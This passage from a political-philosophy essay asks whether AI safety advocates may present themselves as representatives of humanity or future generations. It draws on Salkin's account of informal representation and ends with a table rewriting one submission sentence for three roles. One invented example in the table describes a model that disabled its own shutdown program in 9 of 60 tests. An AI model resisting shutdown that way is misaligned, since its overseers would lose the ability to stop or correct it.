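Rubenstein thinks better of a report on Ghana's health insurance that Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations published in 2011. They said the scheme might cover as few as 18% of Ghanaians, when the national insurance authority's figures implied 62%. The authority called the report sloppy, but later changed its method and arrived at a much lower figure than before. Unlike in the Congolese case, Ghanaian officials could check Oxfam's claim and remained in charge of the policy. But Oxfam was so well known that the World Bank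 kept referring to "the Oxfam report" and largely ignored the Ghanaian organisations that had helped to commission it.

AI safety advocates can have this kind of power without claiming to represent anyone. LawAI says its work has "significantly shaped regulatory implementation" in the European Union, and that people from its programmes have gone on to senior roles in the American government, the EU's AI Office and leading AI companies. This is not improper, but an official who applied Rubenstein's standard would want to know which rules LawAI had helped to write, whom those rules would burden, and whether those people had a chance to object. She should ask the same questions of AI companies, which usually have more power.

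An organisation that accepts this standard has a good answer to critics who say nobody elected it. It can publish its meetings with officials, its drafts and its funding, and let people judge what it did. But an organisation's power only justifies scrutinising it, so a small organisation that wants to be included in policy discussions will need another argument.

The standard also works better for living people than for future ones. Congolese miners could say that the law had put them out of work. If a safety organisation persuades governments to adopt a policy that harms only people in 2150, nobody will be able to complain until it is too late to hold the organisation responsible.

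### When the audience decides

An advocate may give careful evidence as an expert and still be treated as a spokesperson. Salkin's *Speaking for Others* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a neighbour complains to a council on his own behalf and finds that the councillors treat his complaints as the whole neighbourhood's.

Suppose a minister asks an engineer about a failed safety test, then asks, "And what would future generations want us to do?" If the minister relies on the answer, she has made the engineer a representative of future generations. The role applies only to that audience and setting, so someone a minister in London treats as a representative is not automatically one in Geneva.

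Salkin uses the term conscription for cases where an audience treats someone as speaking for a group and that person is unwilling or unaware. She introduced it in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021). Conscripts with little influence over what the audience thinks have few duties. Those with a lot of influence may have to represent the group properly or disown the role, unless that would be too great a burden or the audience chose them for degrading reasons. An AI safety organisation with regular access to ministers could correct them in a sentence, which is hardly a burden.

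The audience has duties too. Under the test in Salkin's summary of *Speaking for Others*, an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only if four conditions hold:

- It is reasonable to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group.
- The person is willing to do so.
- The group has authorised the person, or would.
- Any presumption against treating the person this way has been overcome.

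An advocate who says "I don't speak for future generations" doesn't meet the condition that a representative be willing, so a minister shouldn't treat the advocate as their representative. The disclaimer can't stop her from doing so, but it makes clear that she would be wrong to.

Salkin developed this theory mainly for oppressed and marginalised groups, whose members already exist. Salkin also writes that any group can have an informal representative, even a group whose members don't realise they belong to it, such as gig workers with shared interests. But gig workers can find out what people say about them and object to it.

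Salkin's account of how people become representatives extends easily to groups that don't exist yet. A person needs only an audience that treats them as speaking for the group, and a minister can form beliefs about people in 2150 on an advocate's word. The duties are much harder to extend, because Salkin says that representatives of marginalised groups must consult them, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent, and nobody can do any of this with people in 2150. We could ask whether those people would authorise the advocate, but the answer would be a guess, as it is with Byskov and Hyams' hypothetical acceptance. An advocate can therefore gain the influence of a representative of future people without being able to carry out the duties that make such influence acceptable when the people represented are alive.

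Salkin's rule that only a representative authorised by a group can make concessions for it still applies in full. If a safety organisation that wanted a ban on superintelligence settles for a licensing scheme, it has compromised on its own demand, and a minister can't announce that future generations have agreed to licences.

Salkin also discusses the journalist George Monbiot's complaint that world leaders saw Bono as the representative of the poor and so didn't invite the poor themselves. A spokesperson for "humanity" can likewise displace living people who could have spoken for themselves, such as a content moderator from Nairobi. A spokesperson for people in 2150 doesn't displace them, because they can't yet speak for themselves.

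### One sentence, rewritten

This invented sentence could appear in a submission to a government: "On behalf of humanity, we call on you to stop companies from training more powerful AI systems until people can reliably switch them off." The table has a version of it for each of the three roles, also with invented details.

| Role | Rewritten sentence | What an official could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Expert witness | "In 9 of our 60 tests, the model disabled the program that was meant to switch it off, so we advise against training more powerful systems until developers can prevent this." | Has another laboratory repeated the tests? |
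| Carrier of an argument | "Before you decide, you should hear the case against training more powerful systems until people can reliably switch them off, however few people agree with it." | Is anyone else making this case, and who could answer it? |
| Holder of power | "We helped to draft the clause that would stop this training, three donors pay for our work, and we attach the objections of the companies and patients who could lose by it." | Who else saw the draft, and what did you change because of the objections? |

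The proposal is the same in every version, but the suggestion that eight billion people support it is gone. The official never had any evidence of that support, so she has lost nothing she could have used to justify her decision.

Advocates who don't claim to speak for humanity do lose something, because "on behalf of humanity" is easier to remember than 9 tests out of 60 and sounds more urgent. Bliss found that the existential-risk lawyers tended to stress uncertainty and distrust strong emotions, which is almost the opposite of what usually builds a mass movement. A speaker at a rally may have good reason to talk about humanity, but an official who has to justify a ban in writing can't cite the slogan as a reason.

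The engineer can still mention people not yet born in the submission, for example by adding, "A system that nobody can switch off would also affect people born long after we are dead." This way, the engineer tells the official who might suffer without suggesting that those people have appointed anyone to speak for them.

A submission can combine all three roles if it keeps them separate. The engineer might report her tests, argue for a halt and declare that she helped draft the clause. The official could then check the tests, find someone to answer the argument and ask who else had worked on the draft. The engineer should also write that she speaks only for her organisation. If the minister still introduces her as the voice of future generations, she should correct the minister before giving evidence.
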